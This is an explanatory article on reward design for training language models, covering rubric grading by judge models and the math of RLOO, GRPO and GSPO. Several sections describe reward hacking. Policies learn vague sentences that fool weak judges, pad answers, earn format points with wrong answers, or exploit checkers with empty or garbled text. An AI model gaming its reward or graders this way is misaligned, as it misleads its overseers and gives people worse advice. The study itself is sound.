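# Reward design for scoring whole model outputs and rubric-based grading of professional advice

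## How a reward trains a language model, and what a rubric is

Reinforcement learning trains a system by grading its outputs with numbers and adjusting the system so that highly graded outputs become more common. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it late in training, when the model can already continue text and answer questions in conversation. To improve the answers, developers need a way to tell better ones from worse ones. For an arithmetic question, a short program can compare the answer with the correct one. For the kind of advice a doctor or lawyer gives, developers have turned since 2025 to the rubric, a list of written criteria that a second language model applies to each answer.

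### One training step

The model being trained is called the *policy*. A *response* is one complete answer the policy gives to a prompt, and the *reward* is the number that response receives. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward in this setting usually applies to the whole response rather than to individual words (textbooks call this a bandit problem).

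*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical training step. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It generated 16 responses to each medical or scientific question, choosing words with some randomness so that the responses differed. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, graded each response using a rubric for that question. The GRPO (group relative policy optimization) algorithm then compared the 16 rewards with one another and adjusted the policy's parameters.

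A made-up case with four responses shows the arithmetic. A parent writes that her three-year-old has had a fever since last night and asks whether to go to hospital. The rubric's four criteria use the weights that Gunjal and colleagues gave to criteria they labelled essential, important, optional and pitfall.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names signs that call for urgent care, such as trouble breathing | 1.0 | met | – | – | met |
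| Says what to watch at home, such as how much the child drinks | 0.7 | met | met | – | met |
| Explains in plain words why a fever occurs | 0.3 | – | met | – | met |
| Avoids recommending aspirin | 0.9 | met | met | met | met |
| **Reward** (weights met ÷ 2.9) | | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| **Advantage** (reward minus the average, 0.72) | | +0.18 | −0.06 | −0.41 | +0.28 |

The update makes A and D more likely and B and C less likely. B becomes less likely even though it met three of the four criteria, because the others in its group did better on average. The update doesn't distinguish the sentences in D that earned the score from the rest, so everything in D becomes somewhat more likely. That would include a wrong dose of paracetamol if D contained one, since no criterion covers doses. The same procedure is then repeated on the next prompts. Gunjal and colleagues had about 20,000 prompts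 in each of their two fields.

Left alone, such updates can carry the policy a long way from the model it started as, sometimes into repetitive or garbled text that happens to score well. Most training runs therefore include a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of a *reference model*, usually a frozen copy from before this stage of training. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) For one sampled response, the penalised reward is

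reward − β × [log probability under the policy − log probability under the reference model]

Suppose the policy is now four times as likely as the reference model to produce response A. The bracketed term is log 4, about 1.39, so with β set at 0.05 the penalty is about 0.07, more than a third of A's advantage. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point, and a smaller one leaves it more room to increase its reward. The penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved, so it is the same for a change that helps patients as for an equally large one that exploits a mistake in the grading.

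### Criteria, weights and the judge

The word rubric comes from education, where teachers use written criteria so that two markers grade the same essay in the same way. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, lists four properties: the criteria are explicit, they stand in a stated relation to each other, they divide quality into independent parts, and a grader can check each part separately and get the same result again. Rubrics have these properties to very different degrees. Lambert reprints one for a prompt that asks a museum curator to suggest five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. It requires that the response has exactly five artefacts and that it "conveys a sense of intrigue and mystery". Both criteria are tagged as hard rules, although checking the first only requires counting and two curators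 might well disagree about the second.

A *criterion* is one such line, and in most of the work on training it is answered yes or no. Its *weight* is how much it counts in the total. Some rubrics give faults a negative weight. Gunjal and colleagues instead worded faults as things to avoid, so a response earns credit for avoiding them, as with the aspirin line above. The *judge* is the language model that decides whether a response meets a criterion; some papers call it a verifier or a grader. A *fixed rubric* is one that its authors finish before they see the responses and don't change afterwards.

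### Measuring a model and training one

Developers can use a rubric to measure a finished model. They collect the model's responses to a set of test prompts, have a judge grade them against the rubric, and report the average score. The rubric can also supply the reward during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a paper on protecting such rewards, reports that rubrics were used first for measurement and later for training. The criteria can be identical in both uses, but mistakes do far more harm in training.

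When a rubric is used only to evaluate models, it does not affect their responses. A judge that wrongly credits one criterion in ten will make the scores too high, but probably by a similar amount for most models, so a comparison between two models may still be valid. In training, the scores change the responses. If the judge credits some kind of sentence too easily, the model is rewarded for writing such sentences and learns to write them more often, so a grading error that was rare at the start becomes common.

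Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They first compared GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on medical responses with the majority verdict of three stronger models. The two agreed 82.9% of the time, and in 10.3% of cases GPT-4o-mini gave credit that the majority refused. That is accurate enough for rough measurement. They then trained a policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and regularly checked the criteria for which the policy had just begun to receive credit. All three stronger models rejected 39% of that new credit early in training and 65% by the end. These figures can't be compared directly with the 10.3%, which is a share of all verdicts rather than of new credit. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share of new credit rejected stayed between 15% and 21% without climbing. The three reference models are also language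 models, and Mahmoud and colleagues treat their verdicts as a better standard, but not as the truth.

HealthBench, an outside test of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, gave a similar result. The policy trained with the weak judge improved up to step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training reward did not reflect this decline, since it was at or near its highest when the run ended. Training with a weak judge still had some value, because the policy kept the rest of its gain.

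Gunjal and colleagues report that their best rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than training on a plain grade from one to ten. But GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation, so some of that gain may come from the model learning to satisfy this particular judge. Their 7% relative gain on multiple-choice science questions hardly has this problem, because those answers are scored on whether the model chose the right option.

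Training also requires far more verdicts. Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics have 7 to 20 criteria each. With 16 responses per prompt, a judge that scores each criterion separately must give 112 to 320 verdicts each time a prompt is used. This pushes developers toward cheap judges, and Mahmoud and colleagues cite cost as one reason weak judges remain common. A fixed rubric can also become outdated, because it was written with certain mistakes in mind and the policy may start making others as it changes.

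### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means raising the reward without improving, or while worsening, what the reward was meant to measure. (*RubricArmor* (2026), a paper on repairing rubrics before training begins, uses a narrower sense in which the true goal has to get worse.)

The heaviest criterion in the fever rubric is that the reply names signs that call for urgent care. A careful judge gives credit for trouble breathing, or for a child who is hard to wake. A careless judge also gives credit for "seek medical attention if her symptoms get worse", which is on topic but names no specific sign. That sentence fits almost any medical prompt. Once a few responses containing it have scored well, the updates make it more common, until most replies include it. The average reward rises, but parents learn nothing more about when to go to the hospital. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases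 of wrong credit by cause, using a language model to describe each one. In 21.1% of them, the judge had checked only the broad topic and not the precise claim.

Lambert separates reward hacking from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. A policy that hacks its reward does earn more of it, even on new prompts, but the reward is only a stand-in for good advice. Economists know this problem as Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

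Chen and colleagues argue that splitting quality into separate, checkable criteria makes a reward harder to game. That is plausible when the alternative is a single score with no stated grounds, and a list of criteria at least lets an engineer see which criterion the policy is exploiting. But a better judge would fix only the problem with the vague sentence about worsening symptoms. It would not penalize the wrong dose in response D, which scored a perfect 1.00 under a rubric with no criterion for doses. Mahmoud and colleagues found this problem of missing criteria even with their stronger judge. Models that graded with the rubric preferred the trained policy, while models that compared the answers without it preferred the original.

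### Answers with a key and answers without one

Mathematics and programming avoid much of this difficulty because a computer can check the result. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes the usual checks, which are an exact match with the known answer or unit tests that run the program on set inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Both require a known correct result. Gunjal and colleagues point out that such a reward is formally a rubric with one criterion of weight 1, and checking that criterion requires no judgement.

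Suppose a tenant writes that her landlord has taped a notice to her door and wants her out in two weeks. A good reply might start by asking where she lives and exactly what the notice says. Another might explain the difference between a landlord's notice and a court order. A third might take only four sentences and send her to a legal aid office that day, in case a deadline is close. The best reply depends on local law, on facts she has left out and on how frightened she is. A program can't identify it by comparing each reply with a reference answer, because an equally good reply may share almost no wording with the reference. Some parts of a reply can still be checked against a key, such as whether a stated deadline is correct for her jurisdiction. The worried parent's question has the same mixture, because a reply must get the facts about aspirin right and also strike a balance between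 reassurance and alarm.

In *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, Gold (2026) interviewed Alice Chiao, an emergency physician who grades model answers for Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers. Chiao steps in when an answer is misleading or unsafe, but also when it is alarmist, which it can be even if every fact in it is correct. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Gold that the more subjective a task is, the more trouble AI has mastering it. For example, Mercor hired writers from the *Harvard Lampoon*, a humour magazine, to write jokes and rubrics for jokes, and found that people disagree about what is funny. This evidence is anecdotal, though it comes from someone whose business is selling such rubrics.

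### From human preferences to rubrics

In 2017, according to Lambert, Christiano and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games by having people choose the better of two stretches of play. Researchers began applying the idea to language models in 2019, and OpenAI's InstructGPT made it standard in 2022. In this method, people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains against those predictions. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, also from 2022, replaced many of the human comparisons with those of a language model, which chose between two answers according to a written principle. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) contrasts such a constitution, which is the same for every prompt, with later rubrics, which are specific to one prompt or one kind of prompt. Automatically checked rewards got their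 present name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, from the Tülu 3 project in autumn 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 made them famous. Their success in mathematics and code made developers want something similar for questions without an answer key, so in 2025 *Rubrics as Rewards* and other work began using prompt-specific rubrics, already used for evaluation, as rewards.

Training a model this way to give medical or legal advice raises two questions. The first is how to score a whole answer so that the score still reflects the answer's quality after thousands of training updates have raised it. The second is how much of a doctor's or lawyer's judgement can fit into criteria fixed before anyone reads the answer.

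## Scoring a whole answer as one action

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but a judge gives the finished text a single score. Researchers handle this mismatch in two ways. The *token-level view* treats each token as a separate action, with a reward only after the last one. The *bandit view* treats the whole response as a single action. Both lead to the same basic update, but researchers tend to add different things to it under each view, and those additions determine how many models a developer must keep in memory and how noisy the training is.

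### Why a string of tokens can count as one action

The token-level view treats writing a response as a Markov decision process, the standard description of step-by-step decisions in reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process has states, actions, rewards, and a rule for what state follows each action. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. A contextual bandit is much simpler, because the learner sees a context, takes one action and receives one reward, and then the episode ends. When the whole answer is scored as one action, the context is the prompt and the action is the complete response.

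In a board game, the opponent moves between one of your turns and the next. Nothing comparable happens while a model writes. If the text so far is "Call your doctor if she" and the model picks "vomits", the next state is that text with "vomits" on the end, with certainty. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore just the product of its token probabilities under the policy π:

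π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁)

Only the finished text earns a reward, so every token leads to the same reward, R(x, y). *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the many-step problem reduces to a bandit problem with one decision. This also requires that rewards not be discounted for arriving later. Reinforcement learning often applies such discounting, but Lambert notes that virtually all training from human feedback leaves it out, because the score belongs to the whole text and there is no good reason to count its opening words for less.

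A consultation with several turns is harder to treat as one action. The model does not control the parent's reply to "Is she drinking?", so the next state is no longer certain. A developer can still score the whole conversation and use the update derived below, because the parent's reply, given what she has just read, does not depend on the model's parameters. But random variation in her replies adds noise to the reward.

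*Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) applied the bandit view of text to machine translation. The system produced a translation and learned from a score for it, without access to the correct translation. Using this method to adapt a translator to a new kind of text raised its quality by up to 5.89 points of BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with reference translations. The result shows that a system can learn from one number per sentence, but the researchers simulated the feedback, so it doesn't show that scores from real users would work as well.

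### From a score to an update

Training tries to raise the average reward, which for one prompt is

J = Σ π(y | x) R(x, y)

where the sum runs over every possible response y. The gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which to change the model's parameters so that J rises fastest. The reward of a given text doesn't depend on those parameters, so the gradient acts only on the probabilities:

∇J = Σ R(x, y) ∇π(y | x)

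Nobody can compute a sum over every possible text. The way out is a fact from calculus, ∇π = π ∇log π, which turns the expression into an average over responses that the policy itself produces:

∇J = average of R(x, y) ∇log π(y | x)

A developer can estimate this by sampling a few responses, multiplying each reward by the direction that makes its response more likely, and averaging. Ronald Williams published this method, called REINFORCE, in 1992.

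The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so ∇log π(y | x) is a sum with one term per token, and the same R multiplies every term. The token-level view gives the same gradient. The two views differ only when a developer adds a term that varies from token to token, such as a running prediction of the final reward.

The formula uses R only as a number and doesn't require calculating how R would change if the text changed slightly, so a reward designer can take R from a rule, a classifier or a judge with a rubric. However, the policy is trained only on the score, not on the judge's reasons for it. If one response scores 0.6 because it left out a warning and another scores 0.6 because it gave a wrong deadline, the formula treats them the same way.

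### Subtracting a baseline

Rubric rewards usually lie between 0 and 1, so plain REINFORCE pushes up the probability of every sampled response with a reward above zero, including the worst in the group. On average this does no harm, because probabilities must sum to one and REINFORCE pushes better responses up more strongly. But with only a few samples, the noise can be much larger than the signal.

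In a made-up example, a policy has one adjustable number and two possible responses, A and B, each with probability one half. Raising the number makes A more likely and B less likely, and ∇log π is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. A's reward is 0.8 and B's is 0.6. If the policy samples A, the update is 0.8 × 0.5 = +0.40. If it samples B, the update is 0.6 × −0.5 = −0.30, a large step in the wrong direction. The average update of +0.05 is correct, but half the individual steps make the policy worse. Subtracting 0.7 from both rewards changes the update to 0.1 × 0.5 = +0.05 for A and −0.1 × −0.5 = +0.05 for B, which removes the noise and leaves the average unchanged.

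The number subtracted is the *baseline*, b, and what remains is the advantage. The average stays the same for any b that does not depend on the sampled response:

average of b ∇log π(y | x) = b Σ π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x) = b ∇Σ π(y | x) = b ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the same proof token by token. The baseline in this tiny example removes all the noise. Real baselines rarely do, but one close to the expected reward removes much of it.

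The baseline that needs the least compute is a moving average of all rewards so far. It works badly on a mix of easy and hard prompts, because even the best answer to a very hard prompt may score below the average. Sampling several responses to the same prompt allows a better baseline. In REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, or RLOO, the baseline for each response is the average reward of the *other* responses to that prompt. Leaving out a response's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that response, as the proof requires.

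GRPO, the algorithm in the training step described earlier, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training a mathematical model. It subtracts the average of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Four responses with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.224:

| Reward | Average of the other three | RLOO advantage | Reward minus group mean | GRPO advantage |
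|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | −0.40 | −0.30 | −1.34 |
| 0.4 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −0.10 | −0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.47 | +0.13 | +0.10 | +0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | +0.40 | +0.30 | +1.34 |

The RLOO advantages are exactly 4/3 of the figures in the fourth column. Lambert shows that the factor is always K/(K − 1) for K responses, so including a response's own reward in the average only shrinks the update a little. (Software can differ on the last column. The standard deviation in Lambert's sample code divides by three instead of four, which would give ±1.16 and ±0.39.)

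GRPO's division has a larger effect. If the four rewards were 0.62, 0.64, 0.66 and 0.68, the RLOO advantages would shrink to a tenth of their size, −0.04 to +0.04. The GRPO advantages would stay at −1.34 to +1.34, because the spread shrinks by the same factor as the differences. With a rubric, a gap of 0.02 might come from one trivial criterion or a judging error, and GRPO would give it as much weight in training as a gap of 0.2.

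### Groups that teach nothing

If all four responses score 0.6, every advantage is zero, so the reward provides no gradient for updating the policy. RLOO computes 0.6 − 0.6, and GRPO divides zero by a standard deviation of zero plus a tiny constant that prevents a division error. The same happens whenever the four scores are equal, whether the answers are all excellent or all dangerous.

Groups whose answers all receive the same reward become more common as training succeeds. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulates 6,000 prompts, each represented by a single probability of success, with groups of eight and a right-or-wrong reward. As the simulated policy masters more prompts, the share of these groups approaches one. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards them and samples again. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which used DAPO for mathematics, kept only groups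 with at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

Rubric scores have more possible values than right and wrong, so exact ties should be rarer, but near-ties can be worse than ties. *EFRame* (2025) describes this for a reward that combines correctness with side rewards for things like length or format. Once every response in a group is correct, or every one is wrong, the side rewards decide the advantages, and a wrong answer can get a positive advantage by being shorter than the other wrong answers. The same can happen with a rubric. If all 16 replies to the worried parent name the urgent signs and avoid aspirin, the whole update may depend on whether they explained why a fever occurs.

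### The case for dropping the token-level machinery

In early 2024 the usual algorithm for training on human preferences was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which treats each token as a separate action. It trains a *value model* alongside the policy, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the final reward at each token. A token's advantage depends on how the outcome compares with that prediction. PPO can therefore require four large models in memory at once: the policy, the value model, the reference model and the reward model.

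Ahmadian and colleagues, most of them at Cohere, argued that this solved a problem language models hardly have. PPO was developed for systems that begin with random behaviour, where noisy updates can ruin the policy. A pretrained language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible next tokens. To test their argument, the team varied how far PPO relies on the value model's predictions instead of the actual final reward, and found that relying on the predictions more led to lower reward. PPO also clips updates that would change the policy too much, but this happened less than 5% of the time on average, and turning clipping off did no harm.

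They then compared whole algorithms on summaries of Reddit posts and on assistant dialogues, using two open models, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B. GPT-4 compared each output with a reference summary, or with the reply that people had preferred in the original dialogue data. These are the percentages of wins:

| Method | What counts as an action | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
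|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | each token | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | each token | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | whole response | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, four samples per prompt | whole response | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

The two middle rows come closest to isolating the effect of treating the whole response as one action, and there the bandit version scores only 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points higher. This is good evidence that doing so doesn't hurt performance on these tasks, but weak evidence that it helps much by itself. RLOO leads PPO by 10 to 32 points, but most of its further gain presumably comes from its extra samples and better baseline.

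The PPO figures also need some caution. On the Llama dialogues, PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens against 60.6 for RLOO, which looks more like a failed run than PPO at its best. No people judged the outputs. The paper also does not cover over-optimization, where the reward keeps rising while quality falls, and this matters most to anyone training on a rubric. Still, the simpler approach prevailed in practice. *DeepSeekMath* appeared the same month with GRPO, its own method without a value model, and later arguments have mostly been about GRPO's details.

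### Two corrections to GRPO

GRPO as first published divides each response's update by its length in tokens. Liu and colleagues showed that this introduces a bias. A bad response with an advantage of −1.34 receives a penalty of 0.0134 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but only about 0.0034 if it is 400. Longer bad responses are therefore penalized less per token, while shorter good responses gain more.

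They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics questions with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), divides by a fixed constant instead of the response's length and drops the division by the standard deviation. It made incorrect answers much shorter and kept accuracy about the same. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reported a consistent result with a simpler training method, in which a model trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct responses.

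Liu and colleagues argue that dividing by length would make wrong answers longer whether or not the model was learning to reason more carefully. Many people had taken growing length as a sign of more careful reasoning, and some of the growth may have come from that. Liu and colleagues also found the same division in all five open-source implementations of PPO that they checked, although PPO's own formula doesn't include it. If a model trained on advice starts to pad its weaker replies, the rubric may be at fault, but an engineer should check for this division first. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends the Dr. GRPO change when answers get longer but accuracy doesn't improve.

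The case against dividing by the standard deviation is less settled. Liu and colleagues object that the division gives extra weight to questions that nearly every response gets right or nearly every response gets wrong. Lambert replies that the policy may have most to learn from a hard question with one correct answer among many failures. In the simulation of 6,000 prompts, 17.0% of GRPO's total update went to the most extreme prompts, against 14.3% for Dr. GRPO, and GRPO brought the hardest quarter of prompts to an average success rate of 0.99. However, each simulated prompt had its own parameter, so updates for one prompt could not worsen results on another, as they can in a real model. These arguments and results all concern rewards of 0 or 1. For rubric scores from a judge known to err, the spread in the group with rewards from 0.62 to 0.68 is too small to deserve full weight, which favours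 dropping the division.

The other correction is for reusing responses. Generating them takes a lot of compute, so developers often make several updates from one batch. After the first update, the policy differs slightly from the one that generated the responses. GRPO corrects for this token by token, multiplying each token's term by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and it ignores a token whose ratio has already moved too far in the desired direction. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that this correction is unsound because such reweighting works by averaging over many samples, and GRPO has only one sampled token at each position. The resulting noise builds up over long responses, and in their experience it can damage a model irreversibly. They propose instead that "the unit of optimization objective should match the unit of reward."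 Their method, GSPO, computes one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of its token ratios.

Suppose an update makes one token in a good 400-token response three times as likely and leaves the other tokens' probabilities unchanged. With the limits that Zheng and colleagues used, GRPO excludes that token from the next update because its ratio of 3 exceeds 1.27, but still learns from the other 399. GSPO's ratio for the whole response is the 400th root of 3, about 1.00275. This exceeds GSPO's limit of 1.0004, so GSPO excludes the whole response from the next update.

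In tests on mathematics and programming, GSPO discarded about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned faster from the same amount of computing. The tests used a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. Unstable token ratios affect such models most. After one update, about 10% of the parts that handled the same response were different.

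Zheng and colleagues work at Alibaba, which trained its Qwen3 models with GSPO. Their explanation of why the method works may be wrong, even if the method is good. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compares training a model of the same type with and without the sequence-level ratio as a weight, keeping the rule that discards whole responses in both cases. The two learning curves mostly overlapped. This preliminary evidence suggests that the benefit comes from discarding responses, not from weighting them. Neither has any effect if a developer makes only one update per batch, because all the ratios then equal 1.

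### Where the KL penalty enters

The KL penalty can be applied to the reward or added to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. REINFORCE and RLOO sum the log-probability differences over the whole response to get the penalty, then subtract it from the reward before computing the advantage, as in the formula in the previous section. GRPO instead adds the penalty to the loss as a separate term for each token.

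The difference shows up when rewards within a group are equal. Suppose two responses both score 0.6, but the policy has drifted so that one has a KL penalty of 0.07 and the other has none. RLOO compares 0.53 with 0.60 and gives them advantages of −0.07 and +0.07. GRPO gives both an advantage of zero, but its separate KL term still pulls the policy back toward the reference model. Moving the penalty into the reward while keeping GRPO's division by the standard deviation is likely to cause trouble, because the penalty's strength will then vary between groups with the spread of the scores.

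Liu and colleagues leave the penalty out and explain when they think this is safe. A reward model learned from human comparisons is accurate only for text like its training data, so the policy must not stray far from such text, but a program that checks a final answer doesn't have this limit. *Reasoning Curriculum* also drops the penalty, to encourage exploration. The errors of Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge grew, which suggests that a judge with a rubric is more like the learned reward model than the program. The argument for dropping the penalty in mathematics therefore doesn't carry over to medical or legal advice.

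### One wrong dose in a good answer

An update can reinforce a wrong dose along with the good advice around it, as with response D in the fever example. If a 400-token reply of that kind earns the 0.8 in the worked example, all 400 tokens, including the digits of the dose, get the same RLOO advantage of +0.40. Working out which parts of a response deserve credit or blame for its reward is called *credit assignment*, and a single score doesn't solve this problem within any one response.

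Averaging over many replies can show which details affect the score. If the rubric checks the dose, replies with the right dose will score higher on average than replies with the wrong one, and the other differences between them will tend to cancel out. How fast this happens depends on how common the mistake is. Suppose the right dose adds 0.2 to the reward, and everything else about a reply makes the reward vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. In a group of 16 replies, eight with the right dose and eight with the wrong one, the expected gap between the two averages is 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1, which is a usable signal. If only one of the 16 has the wrong dose, the standard error grows to about 0.21, roughly the size of the gap. The policy will need many such groups before the mistake becomes rarer, and meanwhile some replies containing it will be reinforced. Training on a single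 score therefore corrects frequent mistakes much more quickly than rare ones, although in medicine a rare mistake can be the most important one to correct.

PPO's value model could fix this in principle. A good one would lower its prediction at the wrong dose, which would mark those tokens as worse than expected. But it would have to distinguish the wrong dose from the right one, and it learns only from the same whole-response scores. Ahmadian and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that it would learn this well. However, the replies in their experiments were short, and a 60-token reply has far fewer places where an error could occur than a page of legal advice.

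### Rewards for parts of an answer

A more direct remedy is to score the parts. Zheng and colleagues include a version of GSPO, intended for multi-turn conversations, that accepts a different advantage for each token, but their experiments cover only the whole-response version. *HISPO* (2026) criticises GSPO for treating a long chain of reasoning as one block, and divides it into segments. However, it uses the segments to change how the probability ratios work, which doesn't require judging whether a particular segment is good.

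The best evidence for scoring parts of an answer comes from mathematics. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) adds scores for intermediate steps to GRPO, based on how the model's beliefs change as it works through a problem. On two Qwen mathematics models, it reached higher average accuracy than GRPO and its recent variants, with shorter solutions. It also beat a version that took its step scores from a separately trained model. So scoring steps separately can help when they are easy to score.

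Step-by-step rewards look less promising for advice than for mathematics. A mathematical solution moves by steps toward one answer, and a bad early step spoils the later ones. GRPO's version for step-by-step rewards reflects this by making each token's advantage, as Lambert describes it, the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that follow. Suppose a reply has four parts with normalised rewards of +0.5, +0.5, −1.5 and +0.5, and the third part contains the wrong dose. Counting from each part to the end, the advantages are 0, −0.5, −1.0 and +0.5. The second part, perhaps a sound explanation of what to watch at home, is penalised for a dosing error it did not cause. A developer could give each part only its own reward, but then an opening question that made the rest of the reply useful would get no credit for doing so.

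Some faults can't be traced to particular tokens. If a reply never mentions trouble breathing, no token in it is responsible for the omission. Whether a reply alarms a parent needlessly depends on the whole reply.

Scoring parts also takes more compute, since checking ten sentences of each response separately would multiply the 112 to 320 verdicts per prompt by ten. Asking the judge to point to the sentence behind each verdict would take less, but the judge could point to the wrong one. If every good sentence earns its own reward, the policy can also raise the total by writing more sentences.

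For professional advice, it is probably best to keep one reward for the whole response and add penalties only for errors that a checker can locate, such as a dose outside the permitted range or a deadline that contradicts the statute. However, a policy that loses reward for each wrong dose and gains nothing for a right one can avoid the penalty by never stating a dose.

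## Rewards from rules and rewards from classifiers

Updates such as RLOO and GRPO need only a number for each response. If a developer has the correct answer, a short program can produce that number with a fixed check. If not, the developer can train a classifier on examples of good and bad responses. Both methods are older than rubric rewards, and much of the trouble with rubrics appeared in them first.

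### How a program scores an answer

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the best-known reward built from rules. The company first trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero on problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. It used a template to instruct the model to write its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another, with the final result of a mathematics problem in a box. A program then compared the contents of the box with the reference answer and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The program did not check whether the reasoning was sound.

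For programming problems, the reward came from running the model's code against hidden tests. A faulty program that passes all the tests scores as well as a correct one, so the reward depends on the quality of the tests. Contest websites don't publish their tests, so DeepSeek had an older model write programs that generated new ones. DeepSeek then used known correct solutions to remove invalid tests, and chose tests that known faulty solutions failed. Using a rule-based reward also limited what the model could practise, because DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of training since their correctness is hard to determine.

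Programs can check form as well. R1-Zero received a format reward for putting its reasoning inside the tags, with the same weight as accuracy. It also tended to mix English and Chinese, so DeepSeek trained its successor, DeepSeek-R1, with an added reward equal to the share of words in the target language. For an English question, reasoning with 90 English words out of 100 would receive 0.9. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly worsened results on a coding benchmark. A program can also check length by counting the tokens and subtracting a penalty from the reward for responses over a limit.

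Rewarding form is risky if a model can earn the points without being right. *What Broke & Why* describes a search agent that earned separate points for searching, citations and format. At step 1000 its reward was about 0.50, but the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Giving such points only to correct answers would remove the incentive to earn them with wrong answers, but a model that is rarely right would then get little guidance on format.

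R1-Zero's success rate on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek did not use a learned reward model on these tasks because, in its experience, such models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes a lot of compute and complicates the whole process.

### Correct answers in an unexpected form

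When rules that match answers make mistakes, they usually reject correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives an example in which a problem asks for the probability that exactly four of seven islands hold treasure. The reference answer was 448/15625. The model answered 0.028672, which is the same number, but the grading program rejected it because it was not written as a fraction. Over 500 mathematics problems, this program rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones.

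*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found the same imbalance in three widely used checking programs. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were correct, but the programs accepted only 86% of correct answers on average and 78% on a difficult dataset. On general science questions, they accepted fewer than 60% of correct answers. Such programs can fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes", for example. *TinyV* (2025), a paper on reducing these errors, traces most of them to ordinary language in the response or the reference answer. This suggests that such programs would do poorly on advice, which is almost entirely ordinary language.

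The harm from a wrong rejection depends on the other responses in the group. If some give the right answer as a fraction and are accepted, the policy learns to write fractions, which does little harm. If the rejected answer was the only correct one, every response scores 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group. This is most likely on hard problems. Huang and colleagues also found that the programs rejected more correct answers as the models producing them became stronger.

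One remedy is to have a language model recheck the answers that the program rejects. When Huang and colleagues did this while training a 7-billion-parameter model, its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks reached 57.3%, compared with 55.0% using the program alone. But language models can also accept wrong answers. On the 500 problems with the treasure question, a language model used as the only checker accepted 168 wrong answers, including one whose answer boxes were empty.

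Accuracy on a fixed set of responses is not enough to choose a checker, because some models trained specifically to check answers were more accurate on such a set but easier to exploit during training. Empty characters or garbled text could easily fool every checker that wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Checkers that gave a verdict directly were much harder to fool.

### What "good" means to a classifier

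To build a binary classifier, a developer starts with responses that reviewers have labelled acceptable or unacceptable. The classifier gives each response a score s and converts it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

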